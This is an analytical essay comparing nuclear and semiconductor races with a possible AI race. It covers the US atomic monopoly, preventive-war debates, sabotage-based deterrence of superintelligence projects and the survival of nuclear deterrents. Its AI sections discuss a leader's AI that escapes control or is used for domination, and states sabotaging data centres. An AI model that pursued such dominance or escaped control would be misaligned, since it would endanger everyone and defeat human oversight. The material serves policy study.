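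The American Bravo test helped the Soviet physicists more than stolen ideas did. They had learned little from Mike, an earlier two-stage device, and did not know how powerful it had been, although Beria responded to reports of it by demanding every effort on the *Sloika*. Bravo, a somewhat more powerful two-stage device, exploded in March 1954, and the size of the explosion convinced them that an effective design existed. Goncharov says they ruled out both the *Truba* and a bigger *Sloika*, which left only a two-stage bomb. They worked out how to use radiation in March and April 1954. They had been considering two stages since 1952, so Bravo helped them choose among ideas they already had.

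Matching the American arsenal took the Soviet Union much longer than matching a test. It had only a handful of deliverable atomic bombs at the end of 1951, and Holloway thinks its stockpile was around a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s. Russian weapons scientists later judged that the thousand or so American bombs of 1953 would not have won a war, but that the hydrogen bombs of 1957 could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers. Holloway says they thought the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals, a motive that seems closer to Barnhart's prestige than to Koubi's security. The Soviet stockpile passed the American one in the late 1970s, so the lag in stockpile size was about thirty years.

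### Britain, France and China

Three more countries tested atomic and hydrogen bombs in the next two decades.

| Country | Decision to build | First atomic test | Time from decision | First two-stage hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | November 1955 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5¾ years | November 1957 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years | August 1968 |
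| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9¾ years | June 1967 |

China tested an atomic bomb more than nineteen years after the United States, but it only decided to build one about halfway through that period. The date of France's decision is approximate because officials prepared for a bomb for years before a prime minister formally ordered a test in 1958. Once a government decided to build a bomb, it took between four and ten years to test one. This suggests that the long lags mostly reflect when a state became willing or able to start, not how fast it could build a bomb.

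Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, in 1941, and then merged its work with the American project. After Congress ended the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. They feared depending on the United States, and Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it. The United States was an ally, so Britain was responding to both the Soviet threat and its own loss of rank.

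Britain cancelled Blue Streak, the long-range missile meant to carry its bombs, in 1960 because it was too expensive, and planned to buy an American missile called Skybolt. The United States then cancelled Skybolt, and in December 1962 Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. Britain kept making its own warheads and submarines, but it gave up developing long-range missiles because an ally that was ahead would sell them, and it has bought American ones ever since. France turned down a similar offer and built its own missiles because Charles de Gaulle did not trust the United States to risk American cities to defend Paris.

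China decided to build a bomb after the United States hinted at nuclear attacks during the Korean War and the Taiwan crisis of 1954–55. The Soviet Union promised help in 1957, including a sample bomb, but withheld the bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China continued the work through a famine and went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in two years and eight months, compared with more than seven years for the United States. Chinese physicists knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible and that it would probably have two stages, which Soviet physicists had not known in 1950.

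### States that could have built a bomb

Most states that could have built a bomb did not, so these five nuclear powers are not typical of capable states. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and had its own uranium and a working reactor in 1945, but never started a weapons programme. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Taiwan began secret weapons work in the late 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s, and the United States, which protected both, pressed them to stop.

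Sweden is the clearest case of conceding. It was neutral and lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. From the late 1940s into the 1960s, its scientists studied how to build a bomb. Governments repeatedly postponed deciding whether to build one, partly because the ruling party was divided and partly because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other weapons the armed forces wanted. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up its programme.

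None of these countries has been invaded since. The usual contrast is with Ukraine, which in the 1990s gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia attacked it in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have turned the warheads into a working deterrent, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Still, Ukraine's experience has made other governments less willing to rely on promises.

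An American promise of protection probably did the most to make it safer for a country to go without a bomb. Canada, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all had one for much of this period, and Sweden could reasonably hope for American help in a war. Britain and France had the same promise and built bombs anyway. But the Soviet Union had no protector in 1945, and China was losing Soviet protection when it continued its bomb program alone.

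## Could the United States have used its atomic monopoly?

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one or get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. If it could have done so and chose not to, a country that led in AI might choose differently. If it couldn't, its head start in a very powerful weapon gave it less control than one might expect, and the same might be true of a country that led in AI.

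### A small and clumsy arsenal

The United States had very few bombs for most of its atomic monopoly. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* gives the official count. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

| Year | Bombs (official) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total power, official (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
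| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

The counts may differ because they are for different times of year. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) puts the stockpile at barely fifty bombs in June 1948, so the official figures seem to be for the middle of the year. By those figures, the United States built more than two-thirds of the 170 bombs in its 1949 arsenal during the previous twelve months. Together, those bombs had less than half the power of Mike, a single hydrogen device tested in 1952.

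The bombs were not ready to use either. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that kept them, told President Truman that none was assembled and few people knew how to assemble them. Truman had been in office for two years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) describes him as visibly shocked.

Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs, had 22 bombers able to carry them in 1947, according to Battle, and more than 120 by January 1949, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare. In an April 1950 briefing, Strategic Air Command (1950) counted 512 bombers, half of them equipped for atomic bombs. Only 27 of the 512 were heavy bombers, and the rest were medium bombers that needed bases near the Soviet Union or refuelling in the air. The command had 77 tankers.

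Battle lists many other problems. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions. The Cairo-Suez area, from which planners wanted to launch attacks, had only one runway long enough for a B-29. Photographs of the targets were old, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949. Accuracy was also poor. In the Bikini test of July 1946, a practised crew in perfect weather missed a battleship painted bright red by nearly half a mile.

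### What an atomic attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers from the army, navy and air force under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The war plan at the time, Trojan, was to drop 147 bombs on seventy cities, which Strategic Air Command expected to take about thirty days.

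Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that the attack would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They estimated that it could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The officers did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender, and expected most of its people to resent the United States and become more willing to fight. They thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, mainly for lack of fuel.

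This estimate was generous in one respect, because the officers were told to assume that every bomb would reach its target. In early 1950 a Pentagon evaluation group studied a larger plan and concluded that Soviet defences would destroy half the bombers in a daylight raid, or a third at night. If Trojan had suffered losses at those rates, all before the bombers reached their targets, only about 70 to 100 of its 147 bombs would have arrived. The group also found that the air force could support only a third of the flights in the larger plan.

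Harmon and colleagues still wanted the bomb ready for use. They thought nothing else could seriously damage the Soviet war effort so quickly, and wrote that "the advantages of its early use would be transcending". The Joint Chiefs added that the oil industry would suffer much more than 30 to 40% damage, and described the forecasts about morale as informed opinions on a controversial matter. So the officers expected the bomb to help greatly in a long war, but did not expect it to win a war within a month.

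### What the monopoly did in practice

American diplomats hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, reportedly threatened to "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" unless his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, stopped stalling. He seems to have been half joking. Molotov gave up nothing on Romania and Bulgaria, and the meeting broke up without agreement. By the end of 1948 communists controlled every Eastern European country that the Soviet army had occupied, and had taken over Czechoslovakia in a coup.

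In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for cheating, and the United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

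The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with every country destroying its bombs first and agreeing on controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. It would have required the Soviet Union to stop its project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and to trust the Americans to destroy them later. Even then, the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to make them. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan and would probably have refused any plan that left him behind, even one that did not require him to concede first.

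The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb when it blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. Rearden, who wrote the Defense Department's official history of the period, writes that the crisis nearly led to a military showdown. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and Stalin may well have known this. His forces did not shoot down the supply planes, and he eventually lifted the blockade.

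The monopoly may therefore have kept Stalin from starting a war but given the United States little influence over anything else. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that it made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he thought concessions would look like fear. Soviet archives have not shown that he planned to invade Western Europe, so he might not have started a war even if the United States had not had the bomb.

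### The case for attacking first

Some people wanted the United States to do much more with its lead. After 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give in but was prepared for war if he didn't. Russell later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview.

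The mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to attack at once, thought that war with the Soviet Union was "not a question of whether but of when". If he was right, it was better to fight before the Soviets had bombs. The argument depends on how likely the later war was. If an early war would have killed 20 million people and a later one, with bombs on both sides, 300 million, then attacking early would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of the later war was above about 7%. If the early attack had only an even chance of preventing the later war, the threshold would have been about 13%. Many sensible people in 1948 would have put the chance of a nuclear war higher than that.

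The case for an early attack rested on the weak assumption that it would prevent a later war. Bombing could destroy laboratories and kill physicists, but the Soviet Union had more of both, and only occupation or permanent inspection could have stopped it from restarting its bomb program. Harmon and colleagues did not expect even the full attack to make the Soviet Union surrender.

Air force officers came to the idea of preventive war from military theory, which held that no defence against bombers was complete, so it was best to destroy them on the ground. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes one general as saying, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Gentile writes that strategy in the late 1940s aimed to win a war rather than deter one.

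The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should consider starting "a war of aggression for peace". Soon afterwards the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases if ordered to. Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman had stopped officials from discussing the subject, but ordinary Americans were still talking about it.

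### Why the government refused

Truman told the country on 1 September 1950 that "we do not believe in aggressive or preventive war", which he called a weapon of dictators. He also had a strong aversion to the bomb itself. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, he refused to hand the stockpile to the armed forces. David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Truman said the bomb was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people".

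Officials also thought that an attack would fail. In April 1950 a group of them under Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote NSC-68, a review of American strategy (reprinted in *Forging the Strategy of Containment*). They expected that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviets could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia afterwards. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. By Battle's figures, Soviet and Eastern European divisions outnumbered Western ones by more than ten to one in 1948, so Stalin could have answered an attack on Moscow by occupying Paris.

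The American government also thought it had more time than it did. For most of the last year of the monopoly, CIA analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that expected its lead to last another four years had little reason to start a terrible war immediately. Truman also limited the 1950 defence budget to about $15 billion, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviet Union. The armed forces said it would cost $23.6 billion just to maintain what they already had.

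### China, 1963–64

The shortage of bombs cannot explain why the United States let China develop nuclear weapons. By 1961 the United States had more than 22,000 warheads, while China had none and had quarrelled with the Soviet Union, its only powerful ally.

Kennedy was alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs drew up options ranging from diplomatic pressure and sabotage to bombing. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. That September American officials also discussed a commando raid on the nuclear sites with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader.

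A State Department study in April 1964 advised against attacking China's nuclear sites, because a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, bombing would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and the Americans could not be sure they knew where all the important sites were. The last doubt was justified, since analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and it used enriched uranium. On 15 September, Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let the test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later.

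The Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, during border fighting between the two countries, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. Neither superpower attacked. But China was a much less serious threat to the United States than the Soviet Union had been, since it had no missile that could reach America for years afterwards. The Chinese case shows that a leading country may decline to act even when it could win easily, but not that it would decline if it expected the rival's success to threaten its own survival.

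### Was the lead decisive?

People who say that the monopoly was never decisive have the stronger case for 1945 to 1948. Thirteen unassembled bombs and 22 bombers could not have defeated the Soviet Union, whatever Truman thought about the morality of using them. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough power for complete world domination, and Harmon and colleagues did not think that even 147 bombs would stop the Soviet army from taking much of Europe.

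Norris (2013) argues more broadly in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance in nuclear weapons, including the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles, so American superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of". He also thinks the numbers of bombers, missiles and warheads the American armed forces requested and bought were arbitrary. His history explains why the United States didn't stay ahead for long, but a country that planned to act while it was ahead would not need a long lead.

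The claim that the United States was close to a decisive lead and declined to use it is strongest if the goal was only to preserve its monopoly. That would have required repeatedly wrecking the Soviet bomb programme, not conquering the country. The programme depended on a single plutonium reactor until well after the first Soviet test, and by 1949 the United States probably had enough bombs to keep wrecking it, if it could find the reactor. But the Soviet Union could have rebuilt, so the Americans would have had to keep bombing for years, probably during a land war in Europe.

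The American arsenal became much more powerful after the monopoly ended. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, while the Soviet Union had few and no good way to deliver them to America. That year Eisenhower wrote privately that if the arms race became too expensive, the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. But in August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. With the bomb shortage over, moral and political objections seem to have counted for more, although the risk of a few Soviet bombs hitting London or Paris would also have been a strong reason not to attack.

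In the late 1940s the United States was too weak militarily to win a war quickly, even if Truman had wanted to. Later, when it might have been able to, its leaders still objected on moral grounds. The atomic monopoly is therefore weak evidence that a technological lead cannot be decisive, and somewhat better evidence that a democracy will hesitate to use one.

### Would an AI leader act in its window?

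The main obstacle in the 1940s was production. The United States knew how to make an atomic bomb in 1945, but it took four years to make 170. An AI leader could quickly copy a finished model onto all its chips, which would immediately give it a large workforce of AI researchers and hackers. Its rivals would still have time to respond while it built any new weapons.

An AI leader might also only have to disable computers in a rival's data centres, which would remove much of the moral objection, as Bostrom argues. But a commando raid on a few Chinese nuclear sites would have killed few people too, and American officials rejected one because it would have delayed China's nuclear programme by a few years at most and risked a wider war. An AI leader could face the same trade-off, unless a delay of a few years, or even months, were enough to make its lead permanent.

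Truman did not know that his window was short, but a leading country that expected its rival to catch up within months would. It would be under more pressure to act and have much less time to decide. Governments are not good at deciding on short notice to start wars for reasons that few people in them understand.

### Would a trailing state wait?

Stalin had to wait because he had no way of attacking American laboratories, and his spies could steal designs but not stop production. A trailing state in an AI race might have nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, and could try to stop the leader before it finished.

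In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They begin with two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. A superintelligence could only be decisive if it advanced very quickly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If China believed that an American project was about to do that, it would see the project as a threat to its existence and could reasonably attack the data centres and chip factories first.

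China could do this without starting a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the fighting stayed limited. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because by assumption nothing could deter the United States afterwards. They see three ways to avoid the danger. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the argument for racing. The leader might hide its project, but they think that is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but then the leader could easily lose.

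The danger depends on several things that one can write down roughly. Let *q* be the chance that the leader's project would leave the trailing state helpless, *D* the harm that would do, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let *r* be the chance that the attack would start a major war, and *W* the harm from that war. Then attacking is better than waiting when

*s* × *q* × *D* > *r* × *W*

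If the trailing state thinks being helpless is as bad as a major war, *D* and *W* cancel. Suppose *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1. If *q* is 0.5, the left side is 0.2, and the state should attack. If *q* is 0.1, the left side is 0.04, and it should wait. So a government might tolerate its rival's project for years and then suddenly decide to attack because it had come to believe the project would work, even though its own abilities hadn't changed.

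Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather race whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other was doing the same. A reliable way to check on each other could therefore be enough to prevent a race. This conclusion holds only if both governments think racing is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman do, because a government that thinks it could win safely would still prefer to race. Their argument also does not apply to someone who wants to stay ahead in AI but does not expect the lead to be decisive.

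### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of attack to maintain stability. No state would try to dominate the world with AI, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering a devastating reply.

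Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival would have good reason to act against a superintelligence project however it turned out, because a leader that kept control of the superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. The rival could begin with spying, move on to secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack power stations or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond.

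Under the proposal, the trailing state could hold the leader back, a fourth option besides conceding, redirecting and accelerating. This has some precedent in the Israeli and American attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, though neither of the attacked countries had nuclear weapons.

The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI project is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. A country that planned to sabotage such a project would have to recognise it in time, but a data centre training a superintelligence may look the same from outside as one running a chatbot. A company might also make the crucial advance by improving its methods, without building anything new. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that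 tests of AI ability are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead, and by how much. American analysts misjudged the timing of the Soviet bomb by nearly four years, even though a bomb programme needs mines, reactors and tons of pure calcium.

Sabotage might also delay the leader only briefly, since the leader could keep copies of its model in several places and spread its training across many sites. If the attack delayed the project by only a few months, *s* would be small, and the trailing state would have risked a war for almost nothing. American officials had the same worry about China in 1964. Sabotage would work better against a project that depended on one enormous data centre that would take years to replace. The leader's AI could also become good at defending its own systems, and a rival that expected this would want to attack earlier,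 when it had less evidence that the project was dangerous.

Even so, the threat doesn't have to be very reliable to discourage a leader. A government that thought there was a one in five chance of missiles hitting its data centres might well prefer to slow down. But the same threat would also make a leader want to hide its work, and a hidden project is the most likely to cause panic when a rival discovers it.

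### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

All of this would be less urgent if the trailing state could rely on its nuclear weapons, because it could then let the leader finish and still be too dangerous to attack. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find or intercept those weapons, but Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

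The odds favour a defender with enough launchers. The table gives the chance that a first strike would destroy all of them, assuming the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All 10 destroyed | All 100 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers would probably miss at least one if the chances were independent, but they might not be. A new kind of sensor that could find one submarine could probably find most of the others, and hacking into the system that sends launch orders could disable all of them at once. Rendall and colleagues mention that a state could enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. The question is therefore whether the leader could find one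 method that worked against everything, which gives the defender a reason to keep several kinds of weapon.

Submarines are probably the hardest to find. Light and radar hardly penetrate seawater, so a hunter mostly has to listen, and a quiet submarine may make no more noise than its surroundings. AI can pick out patterns that people miss, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded. Mobile launchers on land are easier to find because satellites can watch roads, so a country that relies on them would have more to fear. China has both, but by most accounts its submarines are noisier than American ones.

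A trailing state that is worried about its deterrent can build more launchers and decoys, a form of redirecting that might cost much less than catching up in AI. More dangerously, it could launch its missiles as soon as it thought an attack was coming, or let a computer decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and note that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand". They add that this could happen even if a first strike were impossible, because a government that merely feared one might become quick to fire in a crisis.

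## Why have some semiconductor leads lasted?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it never caught up in computer chips. A chip is a small piece of silicon, a semiconductor, that holds many electronic switches called transistors. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. So a country that took several years to match the best chip would find a better one already on sale.

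Continued technical progress does not always protect the leader. Japanese companies took most of the market for memory chips from American ones in under ten years, and South Korean companies later took it from the Japanese. Today the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. But these countries were all on the same side in the Cold War and bought machines, licences and chips from one another. The Soviet Union was mostly outside that trade, and China has been partly outside it since October 2022, when the United States restricted what companies could sell it. The Soviet Union never took the lead, and China has not yet done so. Being cut off from trade may have held them back, or they may have had problems of their own.

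### How the Soviet Union came to copy IBM

Soviet engineers started close behind the West. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) recounts that in 1951 they completed the first computer in continental Europe that stored its own programs, two years after Britain had one. They also worked hard on analogue computers, which represent numbers as voltages and suit engineering calculations. American companies discovered that digital computers could also keep accounts and records, and sold thousands of them to businesses. Soviet planners took this use seriously only in the 1960s.

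They then wanted a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Their first attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and Goodman doubts that factories built more than 1,000 of them. IBM launched its own family, the System/360, at almost the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to base their next family of computers, Ryad (Russian for "series"), on IBM's System/360. The Ryad machines would run the same instructions as IBM's, so they could use the huge stock of IBM software. East Germany, which was already copying IBM, argued for the idea. CIA analysts thought this approach was a sensible way to avoid risk. In the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), they wrote that it sometimes saved staff and time, and that IBM's technical documents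 helped the developers more than its hardware did.

The Soviet Union was accelerating rather than conceding, but it did so by copying. By Goodman's account, 70 or 80 organisations and several hundred thousand people worked on Ryad. Soviet chip makers also copied American designs. According to Flamm's (2024) review of *Chip War*, the book's author, the historian Chris Miller, blames the policy on the poor judgement of one powerful official. Flamm points out that many Western companies also tried to let others pay for the research and then copy the results, usually without much success. That suggests the strategy itself was partly to blame.

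### Copying a moving target

A company that copies a rival's product can't start until that product exists. Suppose copying takes seven years and the leader's products double in power every two years. When the copy goes on sale, the leader's newest product will be 2^3.5, or about 11, times as powerful. If the copier immediately starts on that product, its next copy will be just as far behind seven years later. It can close the gap only by copying faster or by designing something of its own.

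The first two Ryad families fit this pattern. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that customers received the models in each family seven to eight years after IBM's equivalents. The table gives its estimates for other products, based on the first delivery to a customer.

| Product | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors (a computer's central processor on one chip) | 4 to 6 years |
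| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes modelled on IBM's | 7 to 8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

Comparing first delivery dates understates the gap for a country that makes only a few of a product, and often makes them badly. The analysts thought that accounting for quality, quantity and cost would add about four years to the mainframe gap. The lag in new models had not grown between the two Ryad families. In 1980 the agency had predicted that the Soviet bloc would still be using computers like the Western models of the early 1970s in the late 1980s. That implies a gap of about fifteen years, but the forecast covered computers in use, many of which are old.

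Low output was one reason Soviet factories could not copy faster. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. A factory that makes millions of chips soon finds out which steps ruin them, and so raises its yield, the share of chips that work. The cost of each chip therefore falls as total output grows, which Flamm calls a learning curve. If, for illustration, the cost fell by 20% each time total output doubled, a company that had made a hundred times as many chips as its rival could make them for about 23% of the rival's cost, and one that had made a thousand times as many for about 11%. A government might pay five or ten times the normal price for the chips in a missile, but would be unlikely to do so for those in every office and factory.

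Skill was another obstacle. Goodman distinguishes a product from the know-how needed to design, build and maintain it, and buying the product may teach the buyer very little. Even buying a whole factory might not be enough. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on thin wires. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first eighteen months, less than 5% of its capacity. According to the CIA, the cause was poor Soviet metal. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory itself in 1976.

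The lag also helped sustain itself, because Soviet engineers had worse computers for designing new ones. People expect a stronger version of this feedback from AI that does research. Western intelligence may have made the lag worse. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* describes CIA efforts to ensure that many of the American chips reaching Soviet engineers were faulty.

The Soviet Union may have had as many as half of the world's engineers by 1991, according to CSIS. But its factories put quotas ahead of quality, secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had done, and travel restrictions kept them from learning in person abroad. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, Frey (2025) contrasts Zelenograd, a centrally controlled chip-making city near Moscow, with Silicon Valley, where engineers moved between companies that were trying different things.

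These faults make the Soviet case hard to interpret. Frey notes that Japanese companies also built their success on refining Western inventions, and Japan caught up. So copying could work for a country with competitive manufacturers, foreign customers and open access to American technology.

### Did the gap hurt the Soviet armed forces?

Flamm warns that the CIA's estimates may overstate the military gap, because they compared chips on sale, not those in laboratories or weapons. The National Security Agency had a higher opinion of Soviet electronics than the CIA did. In the mid-1980s it found bugs inside electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Some dated from the mid-1970s, and their chips impressed the agency's engineers. Flamm thinks the armed forces got most of what they needed, at a very high cost, while civilian industry faced shortages.

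A secret 1983 American estimate, since released as the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West's overall and as much as fifteen years behind in some kinds of computing. It also found that the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies, so its lag in chips had not kept it from gaining ground elsewhere.

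But being behind in chips did hurt the Soviet Union in precision weapons. Miller writes that it had no response to the accurate American missiles of the 1980s, which relied on advanced chips, and that Soviet defence officials feared a non-nuclear strike might disable even their nuclear forces. In Koubi's terms, the loss from being behind was large. As her model predicts, the Soviet Union kept trying, but it did not catch up.

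Her model gives the trailing state a fixed number of stages to finish, but in chips the leader keeps adding stages. Suppose the leader adds one every two years and the trailing state has a 40% chance each year of finishing the stage it is on, so that a stage takes 2.5 years on average. In ten years the leader adds five stages and the trailing state completes about four, so it falls further behind even though it works steadily. What a state stands to lose may explain why it keeps trying, but it doesn't explain whether the state succeeds.

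### How the United States lost memory chips

Japan overtook the United States in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the American share of the market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. The loss spread beyond memory. The Senate Finance Committee heard that the American share of all chip sales fell from 57% in 1980 to 35% in 1989.

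American executives at first blamed Japanese subsidies and a closed Japanese market. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer 2019) shows that the main problem for Intel, which had pioneered the DRAM, was its own factories. In 1986 Japanese companies had an average yield (the share of chips that work) of about 75%, and American companies about 60% on similar chips. If both spent the same on each silicon wafer of chips, each working American chip cost 25% more. Intel's yields had routinely been 10 to 20% in the 1970s, but it could charge high prices then because nobody else made the same products.

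A slump in computer sales in 1985 turned this weakness into a crisis. The DRAM market shrank by 60%, and every American company that made DRAMs for sale to others left the business, except Texas Instruments and Micron. Irwin notes that falling demand, not lost market share, caused three-quarters of the fall in American revenues that year. The Japanese companies also lost money but could bear losses for longer, probably because many had close ties to a large bank.

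### Intel leaves memory

Rumelt writes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from over 80% in the 1970s to 2 or 3% in 1984. The company lost $173 million in 1986. Its leaders decided to abandon DRAM and concentrate on microprocessors, which were already profitable. Lécuyer cites research that partly credits middle managers, who had been moving factory capacity to microprocessors since 1983.

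This is a clear case of redirecting, but Intel also had to catch up in manufacturing. It had licensed Japanese companies to make its earlier microprocessors, so changing products alone would not have protected it from them. From 1985 it refused to license its new processor, the 386. It also adopted Japanese equipment and methods, and developed a rule called "copy exactly", which required every factory to reproduce the process and machines of the one that developed a new chip. By the early 1990s its factories were as productive as those of its main Japanese rivals, and by 1992 it was the largest chip manufacturer in the world. Copying worked much better for Intel than for the makers of Ryad because Intel could buy the same machines as the Japanese and already made chips in large numbers.

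### The trade agreement

The American government also intervened. In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below what American officials considered a fair price. In a secret side letter, it acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly over 20% of the Japanese market within five years. When Japan was slow to comply, President Reagan put tariffs of 100% on $300 million worth of Japanese imports. The foreign share of the Japanese market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992.

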